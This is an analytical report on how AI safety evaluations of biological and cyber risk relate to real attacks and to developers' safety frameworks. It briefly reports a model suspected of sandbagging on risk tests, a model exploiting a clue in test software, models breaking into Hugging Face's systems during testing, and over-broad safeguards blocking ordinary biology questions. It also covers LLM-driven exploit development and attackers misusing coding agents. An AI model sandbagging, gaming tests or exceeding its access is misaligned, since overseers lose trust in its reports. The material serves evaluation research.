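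Von Csefalvay also asks why an attacker would want a new nerve agent when the known ones are lethal enough. Existing antidotes would work just as well against a new agent that acts on the body in the same way. This is a strong argument against treating 40,000 candidates as 40,000 threats. It is weaker for a compound that escapes existing controls. He concedes that such a compound would interest attackers, though he thought the models of 2022 were no help in finding one.

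Similar limits apply to proteins. A protein that attaches to its target may have no useful effect in the body, and a harmful one would also have to reach the right cells in sufficient quantity. In an earlier account of a protein model it developed with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI called computer tests "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean greater usefulness in the real world.

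The low success rates in the table offer little protection alone, because a team that can test 300 candidates needs only one that works. But the phage researchers found their 16 working viruses by building and testing hundreds of harmless candidates in a well-equipped laboratory. Someone trying to design a dangerous agent would have to do similar work with hazardous material, without harming themselves or attracting attention. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) adds that a sequence a model rates as plausible may still not produce a living organism, because a genome also has to copy itself, regulate its genes and suit its host.

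Even then, the design is only one of the steps needed to cause severe harm, as OpenAI notes in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. A model that improved only the design would not make the later steps any easier.

Few people seem to be trying to produce malicious proteins. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried. His evidence comes from orders that companies have noticed, so it is less informative about sequences the software would have missed.

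### What a test of listed agents cannot detect

These obstacles make it less likely that a new design would lead to an attack, but they don't make a list-based test any better at measuring design ability. Two models that correctly answer the same 60% of questions about known agents would get the same score, even if only one of them could design a working protein for an unfamiliar purpose. If a developer then improved that model's design ability, its score would stay the same.

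OpenAI's results give some reason to expect this. Its models improved at designing proteins from one generation to the next, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's main biological risk tests. The two sets of tests measure different skills, and designing a medical protein is not itself dangerous. But someone who saw only the risk scores would not have known that the models were getting better at protein design.

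Evaluators could measure design ability without asking a model to design anything harmful. They could ask it to design proteins for harmless targets with unpublished structures, have a laboratory make the proteins, and track the success rate from one model to the next. The GPT-6 experiments already come close to this. Such a test would detect changes in design ability that questions about known agents could not. As with the proxy questions in WMDP, though, evaluators would still have to judge how well success on a harmless task predicts success on a dangerous one. The test would also be slower and more expensive than a written one.

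### Novel biology in the 2026 system cards

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said AI could not yet create entirely unknown biological threats, according to Fortune (2025). The company was more immediately concerned that its models would help people with limited scientific knowledge. Its safety framework from that year made a similar distinction, linking the High level of biological capability to known threats and the Critical level partly to novel ones.

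Most of the published biological results still concern the first kind of threat. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology laboratories that refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 correctly answered 78.3% of the questions on a test of knowledge about biological risk, compared with 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Their scores differ because Astra refuses more often, so its score understated what the underlying model knew by at least 15 percentage points.

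OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on that measure. The company's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The system card states that its tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the model's capacity for biological harm.

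On the same day, OpenAI corrected one of Astra's other biology results from 61.6% to 59.2%. The evaluators had let Astra, but not the models it was compared with, search the web. The error was small, but it favoured the newer model for a reason unrelated to its own knowledge.

Some evaluations test work closer to design. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model did well at carrying out protein-design workflows and reproducing published AI tools for biology. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for these tests. Reproducing a published tool is a task with a known answer, as in CyberGym, but a design workflow can lead to a protein that nobody has described.

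The GPT-6.2 card also reports on threat ideation, the ability to come up with new ways of causing harm. Mowshowitz's summary says two leading experts found the model weak at this overall. The model improved slightly on the Critical-level tests. The outside evaluators disagreed about its wider biological ability. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses.

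Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 recognised the tests and did worse than it could have (sandbagging), partly because SecureBio's tests showed signs of this. If he is right, the scores understate the model's ability. But the model may simply be poor at inventing threats, and two experts' judgements aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. A better check would have judges compare the model's ideas with those of human specialists without knowing which are which.

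OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, and is developing four representative scenarios to analyse in more detail. Unlike questions about established agents, these scenarios can test whether a model can work on a problem that has no published solution, though four scenarios can't cover every new threat.

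## Records of real attacks: how much harm comes from known methods

Benchmarks built from known examples leave out new threats, and how much this matters depends partly on how often attackers use new methods. Biological and chemical attacks are too rare to show a pattern, but companies and governments record thousands of cyberattacks a year. Most of these begin with methods that defenders have known about for years. Many don't involve a software flaw, so a benchmark of known flaws doesn't test the methods used in those attacks either.

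### How attackers get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, which it defines as incidents where data was confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorised party. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16% and with stolen or misused credentials in 13%. In another 6% they used pretexting, winning someone's trust with an invented story.

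The 31% figure covers every exploited vulnerability, however the attacker found it, although Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* presents it as a figure about AI.

The figures in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) come only from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Exploits accounted for 32% of the 2025 cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, accounted for 11%, stolen credentials for 9% and email phishing for 6%. SecurityWeek reports that in attacks on cloud systems, exploits accounted for only 6% and voice phishing for 23%.

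In *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, attributes 60% of intrusions to phishing and 21.3% to exploited vulnerabilities. The dataset contains 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. But activists flooding websites with traffic caused almost 80% of the incidents whose purpose ENISA assessed, so the intrusion percentages are probably based on far fewer than 4,875 cases.

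In the table, deception combines phishing with pretexting for Verizon, and email phishing with voice phishing for Mandiant.

| Source and period | What it counts | Software flaws | Stolen credentials | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, late 2024 to late 2025 | Confirmed data breaches | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Its own investigations with a known way in | 32% | 9% | 17% |
| Mandiant, 2025, cloud only | Its investigations of cloud systems | 6% | 16% | 38% |
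| ENISA, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Intrusions at EU organisations | 21% | Not among the main routes | 60% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how each organisation sorts its cases. For example, ENISA counts malicious advertising as phishing, while Mandiant counts it separately. The routes also overlap, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may have bought it from someone who obtained it by phishing. In 10% of Mandiant's cases, the intruder began with access that another group had already gained.

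The shares can also change within a few years. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing became more common. The figures show which routes attackers chose, but other routes might have worked just as well.

The cyber benchmarks described so far barely test deception. Mandiant describes a criminal group that telephoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for password resets. An AI model's score on hacking puzzles or old software bugs would be weak evidence of whether it could do the same. Benchmarks can therefore omit methods of attack that security teams already know well.

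### How many exploited flaws are zero-days

Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% include both zero-days and N-days, which are flaws already disclosed. Microsoft's incident-response team traced 28% of breaches to phishing or other deception and 18% to unpatched web systems. The 18% is closer to a share for N-days alone. In a much smaller set of cases, CERT-EU, which helps protect the EU's institutions, attributed seven incidents to exploited vulnerabilities, two of them zero-days.

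*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts flaws instead of intrusions. It examines 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. For 23.4% of them, attacks had begun by the day the flaw received its public catalogue entry. The rest had no recorded attack until later, which suggests that most exploited flaws are N-days. However, each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000.

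Zero-days seem to matter more for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware were first discovered because someone was already exploiting them. This exception is large, since Verizon found ransomware in 48% of all breaches.

The same flaw can also belong to both categories. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 all appear to have started as zero-days. At least four groups probably exploited one of them, in SAP's business software, before SAP patched it in April. Google tracked six more groups that exploited it after the patch. Those six needed only a working exploit for a known flaw and a company that had not installed the update.

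### From a patch to a working attack

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. They say that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from N-days, but give no figure. The attack statistics support the weaker claim that attackers commonly use N-days to break into systems.

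Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. In June 2026, they reported how quickly Anthropic's models could do this work.

The experiment began with 18 security patches for the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview received the source code changes and copies of the engine from before and after each fix, but not the bug report or internet access. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the fixed one. With three attempts at each flaw, it did this for 14 of the 18. The first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes each.

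The models then had to turn a crash into a working exploit that read a secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each. Mythos Preview's first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix for that flaw appearing in Firefox's public code. Users had to wait 18 days for the version that contained the fix.

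Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws that Microsoft had patched in the core of Windows in January and February 2026. The models had to work from code reconstructed from the compiled programs, without details such as variable names. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of the flaws. It was also the only model to gain full control from an ordinary account, which it did using eight flaws.

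Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes using 13 of those 14, so ratings based on what human researchers find difficult may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The Windows exploits cost more than that and covered 8 of 21 flaws, and the Firefox exploits took half a day. Experts also prepared the test machines and the comparisons between old and new code, and no novice tried to use the system.

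The exploits would not have been complete attacks either. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. A criminal would still have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The researchers had also switched off the safeguards on the publicly available models.

### What a test of known flaws can measure

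Even with these limits, the study shows that reproducing a known flaw can be dangerous in itself. Companies take much longer to install patches than Mythos Preview took to exploit the flaws those patches fix. Verizon looked at flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

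A benchmark of known flaws may therefore correctly measure much of the current danger from hacking. CyberGym requires an agent to reproduce known bugs, and an agent that can do this soon after a fix appears has completed an important step in a common kind of attack.

But an exploit for a bug from 2017 works only on machines that nobody has updated since, such as some factory equipment and medical devices. A benchmark full of old bugs could therefore overstate how easily a model could attack a company that keeps its software up to date, even if the model had not memorized any of the bugs.

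The Windows test uses recent flaws that the models could not have recalled from training, because Microsoft disclosed all 21 after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Microsoft issues patches every month, so evaluators could keep repeating the test with new flaws. A test with so few tasks is still imprecise. Eight successes out of 21 give a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 59% for the model's success rate on similar flaws.

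### How attackers have used AI

The best record of how attackers have used AI comes from developers' logs. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

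Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 malicious actions in these records to categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This isn't strong evidence that attackers used AI only for known methods, because the researchers had chosen accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. The categories are also broad, so an attack through a new flaw could still count as exploitation of a remote service.

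Verizon offers a more useful measure of novelty. For the typical technique that attackers used AI to program, investigators already knew of 55 pieces of malware that used it. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Anthropic gave Verizon some of its own results, so the two reports are not independent.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 shows that AI can change how an attack is carried out without introducing a new technique. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available hacking tools and had it carry out many stages of the operation by itself. They compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the campaign, similar to the counts for dozens of attackers they considered only moderately dangerous. The campaign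 differed from others because the model chose its next steps and carried them out.

Criminals have also probably used AI to find a new flaw at least once. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit for a popular system management tool. The exploit bypassed the second login step, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's developer and may have stopped the group before it attacked anyone.

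Known examples can also help attackers look for new flaws. Google saw attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. It is meant to help a model notice mistakes it might otherwise overlook. Knowing about listed flaws and finding unlisted ones are therefore not entirely separate skills.

In other cases, attackers mainly used AI to work faster and at larger scale. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check exploits for them. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that in August 2026 attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and list targets in a campaign against hundreds of organisations that used PaperCut, a print-management program.

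By November, Google had found a system called exploit_agent that compared web software from before and after a patch, wrote an exploit and launched the attack without asking a person for approval. Xiao and colleagues had tested a similar process in June, but without the attack itself. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that "for the most part, attackers aren’t using new groundbreaking methods". He said they were pursuing known, unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale.

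AI has also created new targets. The same article describes how suspected North Korean hackers altered a settings file for Claude Code so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. Hiding malware in a settings file is an old idea, but a benchmark built before such programs existed could not have included this example.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers decided what to test by drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They identified seven typical attack sequences, looked for expensive steps that AI might make cheaper, and wrote 50 new challenges. This addresses Lukošiūtė and Swanda's complaint that capability tests ignore attackers' costs. It also lets evaluators choose realistic hazards while using tasks whose answers are not already public. But past attempts can't show which steps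 attackers will use a much better model for.

Records of crimes also leave out tests that went wrong in 2026, in which models behaved in ways no benchmark was designed to score.

### What the records miss

Attacks that nobody notices don't appear in any of these figures. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 52% of the organisations discovered the intrusion themselves. Outsiders such as the police told another 34%, and 14% learned of it from the attackers, usually through a ransom note. Spies don't send ransom notes, and espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days. About 6% of all Mandiant's cases had gone unnoticed for more than a year.

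Records of real attacks probably make known methods look more common than they are, because security software is better at recognising familiar attacks and an intruder who uses a zero-day carefully may leave little for an investigator to find. Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against decoy machines it runs, but only 12 of those 61 were on the US government's list.

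AI use is even harder to detect. Anthropic and Google can examine how people use their models, but not what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators who find an exploit usually have to guess from the code's style whether a model wrote it, and an attacker can remove telltale comments.

The records also describe attackers whose models were weaker than Mythos Preview. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Guru and colleagues studied people using generally available models, none of which was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In July 2026, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to be about as capable as the leading models within 9 to 12 months. If that happens, attackers who now rely on old exploits may be able to look for zero-days of the kind Mythos Preview found.

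Garrity's figures from early 2026 showed little sign of such a change. About 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication, a similar number to 2024 and 2025. He found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI help, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. He concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery.

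But those 1,061 flaws were all disclosed by somebody, often so that the supplier could fix them. They would not include a flaw that a criminal finds with AI and keeps secret. The 1.3% therefore indicates how often attackers use disclosed flaws, but not how many flaws they find themselves. Garrity also acknowledges that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public.

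Even a complete record of past attacks could badly underestimate the average harm if most of the harm comes from rare disasters. Suppose ordinary attacks cost a country $1 billion a year, and each year has a 1% chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion. The rare attack would cost an average of $10 billion a year, ten times as much as the ordinary attacks combined. Yet a 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no such attack. Twenty years without one would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 14%.

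The problem is worst for biological weapons, because there have been too few attacks to estimate what share used any particular agent. No newly designed agents appear in that short record, but this is weak evidence that they will remain unimportant.

But a rare disaster could also come from a known method. The WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world in 2017, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier.

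## How safety frameworks turn test scores into decisions

Developers have to decide how to treat a new model before anyone has used it in an attack, so they rely mainly on tests. Many compare the results with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to try to establish whether the model has a dangerous capability (ruling it in) or lacks it (ruling it out).

Anthropic's framework originally specified which tests would determine its safety decisions, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), preset tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Benchmarks built from known examples can make the same two errors, understating or overstating a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The company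 now has to argue from all the evidence it has.

### Known hazards, new hazards and real-world harm

The table shows the main thresholds for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the wording OpenAI applied in September 2026. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises those in version 3 of the company's framework.

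| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | What the wording covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Known hazards |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all the engineering without people | Mainly new hazards |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal | New attacks |
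| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | Known hazards with catastrophic effects |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons | New hazards with catastrophic effects |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Help people cause severe harm, or carry out the harmful actions itself | Real-world effect |

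Questions about documented hazards suit the thresholds for known weapons fairly well, though they test what a model knows, not what a novice could do with that knowledge. They suit the other thresholds poorly. A model could get a perfect score on old software flaws and still be unable to find a zero-day in a system with strong, up-to-date protection.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The company covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models into tiers. It published the framework to comply with a California law.

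Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that document, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It adds that the High threshold requires automation, although models might make human attackers far more effective before they could automate an attack. If so, a developer could correctly rate a model below the threshold while criminals were already doing much more damage with it.

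### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic could release a model with the standard ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal.

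Under this rule, a developer that wants to use weaker safeguards must show that they are enough. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having to show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It did so because, in its words, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", and called the step precautionary and provisional. Opus 4 was the first model it released with these safeguards.

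In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI examined the evidence behind such decisions at eight developers. They found that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common of these were VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. Models had largely saturated the last two by June 2025.

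Ho and Berg thought VCT was by far the most informative of the three benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge relevant to viruses. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, and they doubted the value of LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions because a real attacker could look up the correct version of the protocol.

The other tests were hard to judge because developers published so little about them. In one Anthropic trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not said what the maximum score was, and if it was 100%, no model could have reached the threshold.

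Comparing companies was also difficult. Anthropic reported ten biorisk tests for Opus 4, OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, and four of the eight developers seemed to have published nothing on the subject. Developers also have an incentive to test lightly, since a high score can oblige them to add safeguards that annoy customers.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3. They considered a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score very ambiguous. Their conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's rule required ASL-3 even when a result was ambiguous.

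The laboratory trial with novices, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, later found no significant benefit. This makes a false alarm more likely, but the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit, and Anthropic could not have waited nine months for the result. The question is still open. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the threshold for non-novel weapons, but it treated the model as if it had.

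### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra and judged that the model had reached a dangerous capability threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it said it believed the model met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with additional safeguards.

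Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 old Chrome flaws, was not strong evidence for this. OpenAI suspected that exposure to historical vulnerabilities had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the program. The attempt received full credit because the benchmark accepts control by any route.

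OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it discovered during the test. Other tests also relied less on published material.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how compiled programs function, using 19 privately written programs (four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
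| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets, all but one with a previously unknown flaw | 10 (45%) | 1 (5%) |
| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real software and hardware, run by Irregular | 86 (38%) | 34 (15%) |
| CyScenarioBench: 10 long attack scenarios, also run by Irregular, solved at least once | 9 | 6 |

OpenAI based the rating on all its evidence, but the tests closest to the threshold's wording used a real browser and operating system, both widely used and hardened. The model received the source code, common research tools and a goal. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety and checked the results, but could not give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

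After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account. Nobody had published these flaws, so recall cannot explain the results.

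There is less evidence about how many systems Astra could attack. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert tests covered only two. In Irregular's tests, Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names while their makers fixed the flaws, but this prevents outsiders from checking how well protected the products were. AISI's later Zero Energy runs add one more hardened network. The results show that Astra had the kind of capability the threshold describes, but OpenAI had to infer how many systems it extended to.

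OpenAI's biological rating of Astra was more like Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High after three of four tests exceeded its indicative thresholds. It said that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion. Two of the three tests may be saturated.

Recall of published protocols doesn't seem to have produced this rating. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% threshold that OpenAI set from human experts' results. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that are not online, it scored 48%, well above the expert-based threshold of 36%. If Astra had depended mainly on remembered protocols, it should have done better relative to the experts on the first test than on the second. The comparison is rough, because different experts took the two tests.

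### Ruling out help with new weapons

Anthropic relied heavily on human judgement when it decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons. Specialists tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also cited the weakness of the model's new ideas and its tendency to make mistakes only an expert would notice.

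In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included plant-disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had them, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The exercise provides little evidence about weapons because it had only five teams and a defensive task, but it suggests that a model can replace some kinds of expertise.

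*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the decision but criticises its basis. The expert ratings may have come from fewer than ten people, only three of them for chemistry. On a test of RNA design, the reviewers estimate that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, which had a budget of about $50. A larger budget might have raised the model's score. Anthropic also published no independent assessment of its biological evidence. Tests of new capabilities avoid the problem of published answers, but using few judges and a small budget can still make a model look weaker than it is.

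### What each result can support

The earlier formula S = m + (1 − m)p helps explain why Ho and Berg trusted low scores more than high ones. Recall can only add to a benchmark score, so S is never below p, the model's success rate on fresh tasks of the same difficulty. A model that scores 10% would succeed on at most about 10% of fresh tasks, however many answers have leaked, but a score of 90% is compatible with any success rate from zero to 90%.

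A low score is therefore evidence of an upper limit on the model's skill at the listed kind of task, at least with the tools and budget the testers used. The chance that at least one of many unlisted routes works could still be high.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High score on published tasks | The model can produce these answers | Whether it has the skill, so the score alone cannot rule a capability in |
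| High score on fresh tasks | Skill at tasks of this kind | Whether a person could cause harm with the model's help |
| Low score on published tasks, after a serious effort to get the best from the model | Weakness on the listed tasks, even if some answers leaked | Unlisted routes |
| Low score with many refusals or a small budget | Very little | What an attacker could get from the model |
| Working attack on a real system through an unknown flaw | The capability, for systems of that kind | How many other systems are vulnerable |
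| No success in an open-ended search | Weakness within the time and budget allowed | Longer searches and better tools |
| No significant benefit in a trial with novices | A very large benefit is unlikely | Smaller benefits, other users and newer models |

Even a very low score needs checking. In a test it has since retired, OpenAI asked models which of five similar proteins would attach to a target. Exactly one was correct each time, but the models were not supposed to know that. Some early versions of Astra worked it out because the name of a setting in the test software contained the words "single" and "true". The final version still scored 0%. A model that knew there was one right answer could score about 20% by guessing, so the 0% suggests either that Astra did not use the clue or that something else went wrong.

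### How costs set the trigger

A developer can act on a risk without being sure that it exists. Suppose q is the probability that a model is over a threshold. A false alarm, in which the developer restricts a model that is below the threshold, costs 1 unit. A miss, in which it fails to restrict a model that is over the threshold, costs R units. The expected cost of acting is 1 − q, and the expected cost of not acting is qR. Acting is cheaper when

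qR > 1 − q, or q > 1/(R + 1).

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold is 17% if a miss is 5 times as harmful, and 1% if it is 100 times as harmful. These thresholds apply if the safeguards prevent all the harm from a miss. If they prevent only half, acting avoids 10 times the harm of a false alarm instead of 20, and the 5% threshold rises to 9%.

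With a trigger that low, a high score on a published benchmark may make no difference. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold. Models over the threshold pass the benchmark 98% of the time, while models below it pass half the time because they remember answers. A pass raises the probability to 18%, but the developer should already have acted at 10%. A failure would change the decision, because it lowers the probability to 0.4%, which would justify ordinary safeguards.

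Fresh tasks mainly reduce false alarms. If 90 of 100 such models are below the threshold, the published benchmark would lead the developer to restrict 45 of those 90 unnecessarily. A fresh test that models below the threshold pass only 5% of the time would reduce that number to 4 or 5.

A low score is weaker grounds for relaxing safeguards when a model may have dangerous skills that the benchmark doesn't test. If 40% of the models over the threshold fail the published benchmark for this reason, a model that fails still has an 8% chance of being over the threshold, which is above the trigger for stricter safeguards. In this example, a low score justifies ordinary safeguards only if the benchmark misses fewer than about 23% of the models over the threshold.

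Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for a real threshold, and estimates of R would differ widely. The calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements matter. Two people who agree about a score may disagree about safeguards because one thinks a miss would be far worse.

### What it costs to act on inflated scores

Restrictions on a model affect those who defend systems as well as those who attack them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks could "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity". The checks could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

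An inflated test score can weaken security if it leads a developer to withhold a model that finds and repairs security flaws. Organisations already take weeks to fix flaws that criminals are exploiting, and such a model could help them fix flaws faster. Without it, attackers using a different model have more time to exploit those flaws.

Biologists face similar problems. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions made Anthropic's safeguards switch the user to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone studying an ordinary disease may therefore get worse answers because of a risk they could not have created.

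Delays also hurt the developer. OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Not all of the delay came from the rating, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A false alarm does less damage if the developer restricts access selectively, for example by letting verified security teams keep using the full model. R then rises, and it makes sense to act on weaker evidence. Stopping all work on a model does much more damage than checking who the users are, so it should require stronger evidence. A developer that sets one threshold with one set of safeguards has to use the same standard of evidence for both.

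### Fresh and private tasks

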